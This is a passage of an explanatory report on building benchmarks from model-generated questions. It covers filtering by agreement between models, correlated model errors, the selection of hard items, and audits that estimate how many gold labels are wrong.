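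Comparing the two answers keeps some correct labels that discarding would lose, especially on hard questions, but it can also pick the wrong answer. In the example with s = 0.05, the label and the majority answer conflict in 2,700 of the 10,000 items. Of these, 1,425 have a wrong label and 1,275 a right one. Suppose the comparison ends with the right label in 80% of conflicts. All 10,000 items are kept, but 615 of them (about 6%) have wrong labels, compared with 1% after discarding. To match discarding, the comparison would have to end with the right label in about 99% of conflicts. That may be impossible, because sometimes both candidates are wrong. A builder who can easily generate more items will usually do better to discard.

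### Whether models make the same mistakes

The formula depends heavily on s, and most of the evidence suggests that s is well above the value it would have if errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

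Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The solvers that get the most answers right may therefore also be the most likely to repeat the generator's mistakes.

Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

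Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models with more independent errors. They compared 38 models by compressing their replies to 100 open-ended prompts. Two replies that compress well together have patterns in common, even if their meanings differ. The researchers then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference.

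A builder could use this method to choose a solver unlike the generator, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The scores also understate the risk of shared errors for a filter, because Tieman and Markou's chance level already accounts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are to models in general. That adjustment is sensible for comparing pairs of models, but a bad label can still pass the filter when both models choose the same tempting wrong answer, even if they are otherwise unlike.

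Requiring several different models to agree gives better results. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six answers were actually correct but in a format the grader didn't recognize. In one of the real errors, all four models made the same assumption about a period of acceleration and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. If one of these models had supplied the gold labels and the other three had checked them, at most 3% of the GPQA items would have had a wrong label and still passed. But requiring unanimity also discards a correct label whenever even one solver gets the question wrong.

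All these studies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the benchmark's gold label. When the label itself is wrong, they count models that agree on the correct answer as sharing an error, so their figures for shared errors are probably somewhat too high.

### Agreement about things that don't exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree on questions with no true answer. They asked 13 models from 2023 and 2024 to write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and mark one option as correct. One example asks which two particles take part in the Peterson interaction, which does not exist in physics, and the marked answer is a neutrino and a neutron. The models then answered their own and one another's questions in new sessions.

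When the solvers gave an answer, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second version, the question writer first invented a textbook paragraph about the concept and then based the question on it. The solvers chose the marked option 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

Clues in the questions are part of the explanation. In the second version, the option marked correct was the longest of the four in more than half of the questions from most of the models. The researchers answered a sample of 340 questions themselves and scored 35% on the first version and 55% on the second, so a person could pick up some of the clues, but fewer than the models did. Results were similar when the models answered without seeing the options.

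The second version is like generating questions from a paper, except that the source is fictional. If s were 0.86 for hallucinated labels, a filter with k = 0.85 would leave their share of the benchmark almost unchanged. The rate for mistakes about real subjects may be quite different, and newer models may recognize more invented concepts. Still, the experiment shows that agreement between models isn't enough to establish that a fact exists. The models recognized invented concepts more easily when the researchers asked directly whether they were real, so a builder could add that question to the filter, though checking that the concept appears in the paper is safer when one is available.

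### Choosing the solver

Having the generator solve its own questions again requires only one model, but it is the least independent check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 attempts at each question in each run. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts at a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1's answers to the same question agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's, but they were no more accurate.

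These older models answered those questions without writing out their reasoning. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first reduced its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. A builder can therefore improve a filter with little extra work by letting the solver reason and shuffling the options between attempts.

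A solver from another company is likely to be more independent, but only to a degree. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 of them and chose the same wrong option in 10. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both failed 12 and chose the same wrong option in 6. These samples are very small, and the second result could be due to chance.

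In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tried to correct majority answers to 150 competition problems, using three open models and 16 initial solutions per question. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16 solutions. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Adding a second model improved some of the weaker results but had no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone. Filtering is easier than correcting answers, because a filter can reject an item without the right answer. A second model may therefore still be useful for filtering if it is accurate enough not to reject too many good items.

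### With the paper and without it

The builder also has to decide whether the solver sees the paper. For a copied label, a solver with the paper only has to find the answer. Agreement then shows that two models read the passage the same way, which helps catch misreadings but adds little to a source check. For a derived label, the solver still has to work out the answer, but the text can make this much easier. In the chemistry benchmark built from chains of facts, giving models the relevant passages nearly doubled their accuracy. If the generator's labels are mostly right, access to the text therefore increases k. But it can also increase s, because an error or a misleading sentence in the paper may lead both models to the same wrong answer.

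Having a solver answer the question without the paper tests whether the question is complete. RealMath's permutation question omits the word "shallow", which appears in the theorem. A solver given the theorem may fill in the missing word and agree with the gold label, while one given only the question should disagree. However, a solver without the paper may also fail because the problem is too hard.

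A builder can have solvers answer each question with and without the paper, then compare the results. If solvers reach the reference answer with the paper but consistently give the same other answer without it, the question may be missing a condition. If their answers without the paper vary widely, the question may just be hard.

### Building a problem from checked parts

An agreement filter works best on questions that solvers can answer reliably, but a benchmark needs questions that they often get wrong. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) tried to solve this problem with CHASE, a method that combines simple parts into a harder problem and checks each part separately. CHASE doesn't use research papers, but the same approach could apply to a label derived from a paper in several steps.

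For school-level mathematics, CHASE starts with an existing problem whose answer is, for example, that Jack has 4 pens. The generator, GPT-4o mini, writes a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, and asks how many Jill has, with 12 as the answer. Two models from other companies, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, must both reach the generator's answer to the new part, or CHASE discards that part and tries again. The combined text never states that Jack has 4 pens, so a solver has to work that out before answering the final question. Repeating the process gives problems with up to eight steps.

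The checkers never have to solve the whole problem, and each part is easy enough for a high k even if the final question is hard. GPT-4o mini scored 48.4% on the finished set of 500 problems, though partly because Patel and colleagues had removed about three quarters of the problems it could solve.

Patel and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a model rewrites existing problems to make them more complex. Of 100 problems produced this way, 34 had errors, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. Checking every part should prevent many of these errors, but the chance of a mistake grows with each part added. If 1% of the accepted parts are wrong, a problem with seven added parts has about a 7% chance of containing an error. A part may also be clear on its own but ambiguous in the full problem, for instance if it mentions Jack's pens after he has already given some away. Patel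 and colleagues accept that some of their questions are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers, since they relied on models to check them.

### Running code

A program's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the derivation is. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, running programs changed more majority answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong at every level of agreement they tested.

CHASE checks its programming questions by running code. GPT-4o mini writes a set of small functions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash writes code to run each of them. GPT-4o mini then combines some of these functions into a larger one, which becomes the reference answer, and describes in words what the larger function does. It also writes a test that computes the expected results separately and compares them with the reference answer's output. CHASE drops the item if the test doesn't run or the reference answer fails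 it. Finally, Gemini writes its own solution from the description, and CHASE keeps the item only if this solution behaves the same way as the reference answer. Of 2,000 attempts, 590 passed all of these checks.

The last check is probably the most informative. GPT-4o mini has its own reference answer as input when it writes the test, so the same mistake may appear in both. Gemini gets only the description and the small functions, so its answer can also show that the description is incomplete.

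A program can only check what its author tells it to calculate. In the clinical example, a model that confuses the two risk reductions could write a program that divides 1 by 0.25, which would do the division correctly and print the wrong answer, 4. A better program uses a different method from the generator's. To check the number of triangles in a Peisert graph with 9 points, it can build the graph and count them instead of using the paper's formula. It should find 6. For the permutation question, it can list all 24 orderings of four numbers and apply the conditions as written. It would find that six qualify, while the gold label is five.

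Testing too few small cases can miss an error. In the graph-energy example, the wrong formula, 4 × (n − 1)!, would have passed a test at n = 3 alone. At n = 5 the graph has only 120 points, so a program can calculate its energy directly. The result is 384, while the wrong formula gives 96.

### Algebra and formal proof

Algebra software can check a formula for all values, while a numerical test covers only selected cases. ArXivMath uses such software to compare a solver's reply with the gold label, but a builder could also use it to test the label itself. For the item about coefficients, the software could confirm the formula for the sum of the r highest indices. It would not show that those are the right indices to add, which the builder has to check in the paper or prove.

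Formal proof can also check the mathematical claim. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a statement and its proof in code, and a program checks that every step follows. If Lean accepts a proof that a stated answer is correct, the wording of the derivation no longer matters. The Lean statement may still differ in meaning from the benchmark question, for instance if only one of them includes the word "shallow".

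*Beyond Benchmarks* describes how translations are checked for ArXivLean, a set of 41 research statements for models to prove. GPT-5.4 translates each statement into Lean, or drops it if a faithful translation looks difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 must then agree that the translation keeps the original meaning, and a person reviews the result. The human review is important because both models could make the same error.

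Models also have to be able to write the proofs. In spring 2026 the best models proved 17% of the ArXivLean statements, and GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per attempt. Newer models are much stronger, so a builder could probably verify more labels this way now. But a label may still be correct when a proof attempt fails.

Outside mathematics, a formal proof can cover only part of an item. Lean could confirm that 1 / (0.12 − 0.09), rounded up, is 34, but not that 12% of the placebo patients had a heart attack or that the question covers the same period as the trial.

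## Selecting hard questions

An item can pass every check for correctness and still be too easy to be useful. If every model answers it correctly, it raises all their scores equally and doesn't help rank them. Builders therefore usually remove easy items late in the process. They can judge difficulty from the question, from the length of the derivation, or from how often solvers succeed.

### Asking a model what is easy

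The simplest filter, used by RealMath, asks a model whether a question is trivial. ArXivMath uses a more specific test, in which Gemini reads the full paper and judges whether a solver could reasonably infer the answer from earlier work that the paper cites. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that many papers settle known conjectures or extend classical results. Suppose earlier authors had conjectured that a certain count is n² + 1, and a new paper proves it. A model that remembers the conjecture can answer a question about the count by repeating it, even though the question looks like research.

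Models are poor at judging difficulty on a finer scale. Yuan and colleagues asked BenchMaker's generator for questions at ten levels of difficulty, then compared the requested level with the share of test models that got each question wrong. For general-knowledge questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.021). When the generator rated its finished questions, the correlation was only 0.089. Spotting a trivial question is easier than ranking questions on a scale, so triviality filters may be more reliable than these difficulty ratings.

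### Counting steps

In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) adapted RealMath's method. They started from 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics and had OpenAI models find theorems with a fixed answer. They then removed questions that took fewer than six distinct reasoning steps or had answers that were easy to guess. Experts inspected the rest, and 1,643 questions remained.

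That total doesn't match the paper's description of the dataset as 20 questions per month in each of the two fields, which would give 1,040 questions over the 26 months from May 2023 to June 2025.

The researchers then tested eight models to see whether accuracy fell on questions from papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. A fall would have suggested that the models had memorized the older papers. The researchers found no significant drop, and they suggest that multi-step questions are harder to answer from memory. But at 20 questions a month, each field has only 120 questions from the six months before the cutoff and 120 from the six months after. If accuracy is near 50%, the difference between the two periods has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points might not be statistically significant. The researchers also compared their result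 with earlier studies of competition and programming problems, not with shorter questions from the same papers, so it is unclear whether the six-step rule made any difference.

A step count also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. The correct derivation of the number needed to treat has about four steps (find the two rates, subtract, divide, round up), so the rule would remove it, but a model that wrote out every operation could reach six. If the generator derives the label, a longer derivation also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

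A question can also seem hard because it has several right answers. *Beyond Memorization* includes an example about monotone sequences with values between −K and K. The question asks for a bound N such that, for some n ≤ N, the sequence changes by less than ε between positions n and n + g(n). The gold label is the number reached by starting at 0 and replacing n with n + g(n) a total of 2K/ε times, rounded up. Any larger N is also valid. Rounding 2K/ε down works too, because the sequence can change by at most 2K in total, and each stretch that fails the condition uses up at least ε of that. A solver that gives this slightly better bound is correct but doesn't match the label, which makes the question look harder.

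### Removing what solvers already know

Having models answer the questions tests difficulty more directly. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HEUREKABENCH*, used this test on questions for AI agents that analyse experimental data in single-cell biology, the study of gene activity in individual cells. GPT-4o extracted findings from 22 papers, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code to reproduce them from the published data. People ran the code and kept the 41 findings it reproduced, which came from 13 papers.

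The generator wrote two multiple-choice and two open questions for each finding, which makes 82 of each type. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet then answered them all. The researchers dropped a multiple-choice question if both models got it right. For open questions, a judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference, and the researchers dropped a question if both answers scored above 3. They wanted to remove questions that a model could answer from its training, without analysing the data.

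People then compared the remaining questions with the findings. They removed duplicates, hallucinations and questions about parts of findings that the code hadn't reproduced, such as a result from staining tissue in the laboratory. This left 50 questions of each type. The reproduced findings give the labels some support before the difficulty filter, and the manual check comes after it. The wrong options have less support, and Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that some may be scientifically plausible because a model wrote them.

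### Rewriting a task until the solver fails

Builders can also make easy items harder instead of discarding them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoSciBench* with data-analysis tasks in biology, materials science and medical imaging. The system takes typical methods of analysis from published research, but the tasks aren't questions about papers.

The same model writes the task and the gold label, attempts the task three times without seeing the label, and judges the results. The task counts as hard if none of the three attempts matches the label. If the task isn't hard, or doesn't have a single answer that can be checked, the model revises it, for up to ten rounds. Harder versions get priority in the final benchmark.

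In one task, the solver had to count the original molecules in a sample using short genetic tags attached to them. In the first version, counting the different tags was enough. The revision added sequencing errors that altered some tags, and the solver counted these as extra molecules in all three attempts. The difficulty is realistic, and the generator presumably had the true count because it had altered the tags itself.

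Three failures could equally mean that the label was wrong. The judge checks for ambiguity, but it is the same model as the generator and is given the gold label. Two models rated the finished tasks for quality, but they were given only the question and the data, so their ratings don't show whether the labels are right.

Later models' scores provide better evidence of label accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.9% on the tasks it generated, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 94.0%. Unless GPT-6 Astra repeated some of the generator's mistakes, at most about 6% of those labels can be wrong. The best score on the tasks from Claude Opus 4.8 was 81.8%, so more of those labels could be wrong. Selecting questions that one solver fails also makes a benchmark especially hard for that solver. Opus 4.8 scored only 62.3% on its own tasks, below several models that it matched or beat on the GPT-5.6 Sol tasks.

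### Why wrong labels collect among hard items

A solver fails an item if the question is too hard, but also if it answers correctly and the gold label is wrong. Suppose that 75 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, the rate found in a hand check of BenchMaker's questions, and that the solver correctly answers 90% of the 925 items with correct labels. It fails about 93 of those. If its answers never match the wrong labels, it also fails all 75 mislabeled items. A builder who keeps only the failed items has about 168, and 45% of them have wrong labels.

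The agreement filter keeps every wrong label and a tenth of the right ones, so s = 1 and k = 0.1, and its formula gives the same result.

In practice, solvers repeat some of the generator's mistakes, so a failure filter removes some wrong labels too. The last column of this table assumes that a solver gives the stored wrong answer 42% of the time, as in the earlier example of shared errors:

| Sound items the solver gets right | Wrong labels among its failures, if it never repeats a wrong label | If it repeats 42% of them |
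|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 9% |
| 90% | 45% | 32% |
| 99% | 89% | 82% |

Better solvers make the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound items.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how selecting images that classifiers get wrong changes the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could check the original labels. Of all the images, 11.1% had a wrong label. The figure was 28% among images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a benchmark builder wants.

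Guo relates these quantities by

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, f is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. With θ = 0.61, π = 0.111 and f = 0.038, c is about 0.21. So most wrongly labelled images matched the prediction of at least one classifier and dropped out. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived, which is why the wrong labels still made up the majority.

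The percentages may differ for questions based on papers, but the mechanism is the same. Guo points out that a strict failure filter works much like a label-error detector, except that the builder keeps the questions it flags.

### Scores that confuse error with difficulty

BenchMaker gives each item a difficulty score instead of simply keeping or dropping it. The generator answers the question T times, and the score is the share of its answers that differ from the label:

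β = (1/T) × Σ [answer j differs from the label]

This score had a correlation of 0.415 with actual difficulty, far better than the generator's own ratings. But a wrong label also raises the score. In the clinical example, the label is 4 and the five answers are 34, 34, 4, 34 and 34, so β is 0.8. With the correct label, 34, β would be 0.2 and the question would count as easy.

Wrong labels may also explain part of the correlation. Yuan and colleagues measured actual difficulty by how often other models' answers differed from the same labels, so a mislabelled item scores high on both measures. However, BenchMaker compares the two derivations when the majority answer conflicts with the label, which should correct some of these items before they count as hard.

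BenchMaker puts high-scoring questions into the generator's prompt as examples and asks for something harder. Together with instructions on how to make questions difficult, this raised the test models' error rate on the hardest mathematics questions from 51.5% to 76.8%. The faithfulness score also fell, so some of the increase may come from bad labels. Any mislabelled questions used as examples can also influence later questions.

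### Combining difficulty and agreement

An agreement filter has the opposite effect. In the example with 1,000 items, it would remove all 75 items with wrong labels, but also the 93 sound items that the solver fails, which are the hard questions the builder wants. Using both filters with one solver and one attempt would leave no items.

One remedy is to use a weaker solver to test difficulty and a stronger one to confirm the label. The stronger solver could be a better model, or the same model with the paper, a program to run calculations, or more time to reason. Suppose it agrees with the label on 60% of the 93 hard sound items and 10% of the 75 wrongly labelled ones. Keeping only the items where it agrees leaves about 56 sound items and 7 or 8 bad ones, so 12% of the labels are wrong. That is down from 45%, but still above the 7.5% before any selection. Keeping only the items the weaker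 solver failed had multiplied the odds of a wrong label by ten, so to undo this the stronger solver would have to be ten times as likely to confirm a right label as a wrong one.

Scattered wrong answers suggest that a question is hard, but if several attempts agree on an answer that differs from the label, as with 34 in the clinical example, the label may be wrong. A rule that keeps any question with at least one attempt matching the label would still keep the clinical example, because one of the five attempts gave the labeled answer, 4.

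Comparing models of different strengths can help too. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. On a mislabelled item they often match it less, because they are more likely to find the right answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They describe the probability that a model matches the label as

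P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so P moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. They fitted two curves to each item, a rising one with d = 1 and a falling one with d = 0, and flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better.

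GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal to be mislabelled. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%. But GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts after reading the judgements of several strong models, so the test and the verdicts could share the same mistakes.

The method also needs models whose answers differ. Land and Bikel had to leave out items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and they treat unanimous disagreement with a label as a warning sign. If no available model can answer a question, the models' answers alone can't establish whether the label is right.

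### What human review adds

Human reviewers can check such questions against the paper or work through the derivation, and a difficulty filter narrows down which items they need to check. In the example, reviewing the 168 failures covers all 75 wrong labels, so no one has to read the other 832 items. But even if reviewers keep every sound item, they need to catch 90% of the wrong labels to bring the error rate among the remaining items back to the original 7.5%. If they catch 80%, 14% of the remaining labels are wrong.

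For Apex, a benchmark drawn from mathematics competitions, the developers of ArXivMath kept only problems that four models each failed four times. They then checked these by hand for errors and ambiguities, which left 12 problems. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the best score on Apex has since reached 80%, so most of the stored answers are probably right.

Human review doesn't always work so well. Reviewers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels from ImageNet-Hard, yet Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects after the failure filter, and an estimated 10% of the images have no correct label, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The selection probably helped, but so did a rule that limited classifiers to 200 of the 1,000 classes.

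ELAIPBENCH, a benchmark of human-written questions about AI papers, filtered its questions for difficulty before people tested the quoted evidence. Writers had to revise a question if any of three small models answered it correctly, and 67% of questions failed this filter at the first attempt. If a person later failed to answer the question from the paper alone, it counted as hard and the writer earned a bonus of 60 yuan.

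On the 209 hard questions, none of the models that Dai and colleagues tested scored above 1%, although the best reached about 80% on the moderate ones. Random guessing would probably score higher, so the wrong options may have misled both people and models, or some of the stored answers may be wrong. The evidence test makes wrong stored answers less likely, but the writer chose the evidence, and a passage elsewhere in the paper could support a different answer. A third expert with the whole paper could compare the stored answer with the one most models chose, without knowing which was which.

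Builders can also measure how many errors their filter lets through. Guo recommends running it on a dataset with corrected labels and reporting the share of wrong labels among the items it keeps. For text questions, a builder could run the filter on the original Humanity's Last Exam and use the corrections in HLE-Verified to count the bad items it keeps.

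## How many wrong answers remain and what they do to scores

Some wrong labels get through every filter, and a builder can only find out how many by checking finished items.

### Checking a random sample

Yuan and colleagues took 80 random questions from BenchMaker's output and checked them by hand. Three had a wrong label and another three had no correct option, which makes 6 faulty items, or 7.5%. A different 80 questions would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For small samples, the Wilson interval works well:

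[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faulty items in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. For 6 faulty items out of 80, the interval for the true rate runs from 3.5% to 15.4%.

A judge model flagged five of the same 80 items, including three of the six that people had found faulty. It missed the other three and wrongly flagged two of the 74 sound items. Its total is close to the human total only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human review.

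A builder might hope to get a more precise estimate by running the judge on thousands of items. If the judge flags a share q of all items, a share t of the faulty ones and a share f of the sound ones, the true error rate is

e = (q − f) / (t − f)

But t is very uncertain, because it comes from only six faulty items. The judge flagged three of them, which is compatible with a t from about 19% to 81%. If the judge flagged 6.25% of a large benchmark, as it did in the sample, the true share of faulty items could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 22%, even if f were known exactly.

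The count also depends on what reviewers consider a fault. In one of BenchMaker's published examples, Lily's brother wins an award for a charity event she organized and doesn't mention her. The question is how she will respond. All four options congratulate him and then complain that he or others overlooked her work. The labelled answer is C, but it's hard to see why A would be worse. Another example, about the areas of balconies, refers to a diagram that doesn't exist. Its labelled answer is still right. Each balcony has an area of 14 square metres, the integral of 3x² + 2x + 1 from 0 to 2, so the probability that one exceeds 8 square metres is 1. Reviewers might reject both questions or accept both, depending on how strict they are.

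### Rejections in RealMath

In their manual review, Zhang and colleagues rejected roughly 6% of RealMath items, made up of 35 mathematics items (5.2%) and 9 computer-science items (7.5%). These percentages fit only if the benchmark's 633 mathematics and 111 computer-science items are those left after the review, so the reviewers presumably started with 668 and 120.

The 6% is the share of items that reviewers rejected for not having a unique answer. It isn't the benchmark's label error rate, because the benchmark no longer contains those items. It also isn't the rate of wrong labels before the review, because a question can have a unique answer and still have a wrong label, as the permutation question that lost the word "shallow" does.

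### Medical scores from case reports

MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark with derived labels, has a much higher rate of wrong answers. Each item describes a patient from a published case report and asks for one of 55 medical scores, such as the patient's risk of stroke. GPT-3.5 matched the descriptions to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values, and human-written scripts calculated the labels. The benchmark's creators also reviewed its 1,047 test items by hand.

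In the 2026 version of *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues rechecked those labels in three stages. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the description, the label, the extracted values and an explanation of the calculation, and let it search the web for the scoring rules. They ran it five times on each item and flagged a label as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. A physician read the reasons for rejecting seven of the flagged labels, all in his own specialty, and agreed with all seven rejections.

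In the second stage, the same model recalculated each score from only the description and the question. Its five runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. Of these answers, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the score as impossible to calculate. These two groups make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the set-up. But if Gemini gets a scoring rule wrong, it can make the same mistake in both stages.

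Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the 286 disputed items without seeing either label. Their answers matched the original label on 10 items and Gemini's on 37. If the original labels were wrong at the same rate across all 286, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The real number could be lower, since the researchers favoured items with the largest disagreements. It could also be higher, because no physician recalculated any of the other 761 items, including 160 on which Gemini's runs didn't agree.

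The errors came from every step of the process:

- **Extraction.** GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value that is physiologically impossible.
- **Calculation.** A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice.
- **Matching.** One item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Some items had several defensible answers. Many descriptions cover weeks or months of illness, but the question doesn't specify which point in the illness to score. Scoring rules also change over time. Older US guidance converted daily methadone doses above 60 mg to morphine by multiplying by 12, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7, so 70 mg of methadone converts to either 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine.

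### Questions written by experts

Expert-written benchmarks can have high error rates too. When Yeadon and colleagues prepared their physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they closely reviewed 99 and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The 95% interval for the error rate among questions of this kind is 10% to 25%, which overlaps with BenchMaker's. The audits therefore don't show whether people or models write more reliable answers, especially since the questions also differ in difficulty.

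The rate for the whole of Humanity's Last Exam could be quite different, because the 99 questions weren't a random sample. The researchers started with 228 physics questions, kept the 144 that had no images and required an exact answer, and then removed those that didn't need several steps of reasoning.

The researchers also dropped 11 questions for reasons such as contradictory conditions or more than one defensible answer. They kept 14 of the 16 questions with wrong answers, so at most two of those 16 can be among the 11 they dropped. Counting undefined answers as well as wrong ones, at least 25 of the 99 questions were faulty.

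### Disagreement with the majority

Once many models have taken a benchmark, their answers can help find errors that the builder missed. The simplest method is to flag every question where most models disagree with the label.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. Majority disagreement flagged 1,140 questions, and an automated verifier that could search for evidence checked 998 of them. It confirmed that 238 (23.8%) had wrong labels and found that 653 were false alarms, which leaves 107 in neither group.

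The 23.8% is the precision of the flags, the share that turned out to be right. Berriche and colleagues warn that it isn't the label error rate. Dividing 238 by 48,662 gives 0.5%, but that isn't the error rate either, because a wrong label that most models repeat never gets flagged.

For the 891 flags that the verifier settled, automatically replacing each label with the majority answer would have corrected at most 238 errors and introduced 653 new ones. The flags are therefore useful only for deciding which questions to check first.

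### Item response theory

Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, takes into account how able each model is. Land and Bikel based their comparison of rising and falling curves on it, and they score each item as

Δℓ = ℓ(falling) − ℓ(rising)

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that a curve assigns to the models' actual results. A positive score means that the falling curve, on which stronger models match the label less often, fits better.

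In the clinical example, suppose a weak model gives the stored answer, 4, and a strong one gives the correct answer, 34. The rising curve might give the weak model a 0.2 chance of matching the label and the strong one a 0.9 chance, while the falling curve gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The weak model matched the label and the strong one did not, and these two outcomes have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 on the rising curve and 0.6 and 0.9 on the falling one. The average logarithms are −1.96 for the rising curve and −0.31 for the falling one, so Δℓ is 1.65 and the method flags the label.

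Land and Bikel ranked 19,164 items this way. They report that 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled, excluding items that GPT-5.4 classed as a matter of taste. One of the wrong reference answers was that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

Precision is lower for the full set of 874 flagged items, of which 81% (about 710) were either mislabelled or a matter of taste. The same was true of about 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550. So the method found only a little more than half of the items that GPT-5.4 considered faulty.

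It also needs many models. With all 114 models, precision in the top 100 was 98%. It was still 97% with 57, but fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. A builder is unlikely to have results from 57 models before releasing a benchmark.

A difficult question can look mislabelled too. Land and Bikel's method flagged six GPQA questions, which they treated as correctly labelled because experts had validated them. On one, about which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry, models that didn't choose the labelled answer mostly chose triisopropyl borate. If weak models answer at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option, the strong models match the correct label less often than the weak ones, as they would if the label were wrong.

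The two audits' precision figures, 95% and 23.8%, aren't directly comparable because the 95% figure covers only the most suspicious 1% of items, while Berriche and colleagues checked most of their flags. Their ten models also included three small ones specialized in security, and this kind of check works better with strong models. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of their 114 models disagreed with the label, 73.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, compared with 91.5% when they counted only the ten best models.

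### What each percentage describes

| Benchmark | Result | What the percentage describes |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | Random finished items with a wrong label or no correct option |
| RealMath | 44 of 788 (5.6%) | Items without a unique answer, which reviewers removed |
| MedCalc-Bench | 279 of 1,047 (26.6%) | Labels that a model flagged as likely errors |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16 of 99 (16.2%) | Wrong reference answers in a selected set of physics questions |
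| Eight cybersecurity benchmarks | 238 of 998 (23.8%) | Flags that an automated verifier confirmed |

Only the first row directly estimates the label error rate of a finished, model-written benchmark, and it has the smallest sample. The 85% validity figure for *YourBench* doesn't belong in the table, because its annotators didn't have to judge whether the answers were right.

### The observed score

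Suppose a share e of a benchmark's labels is wrong. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and its answer matches a wrong label with probability m. Out of N items, it earns (1 − e)Na points on the sound ones and eNm on the others. Dividing by N gives the observed score:

S = (1 − e)a + em

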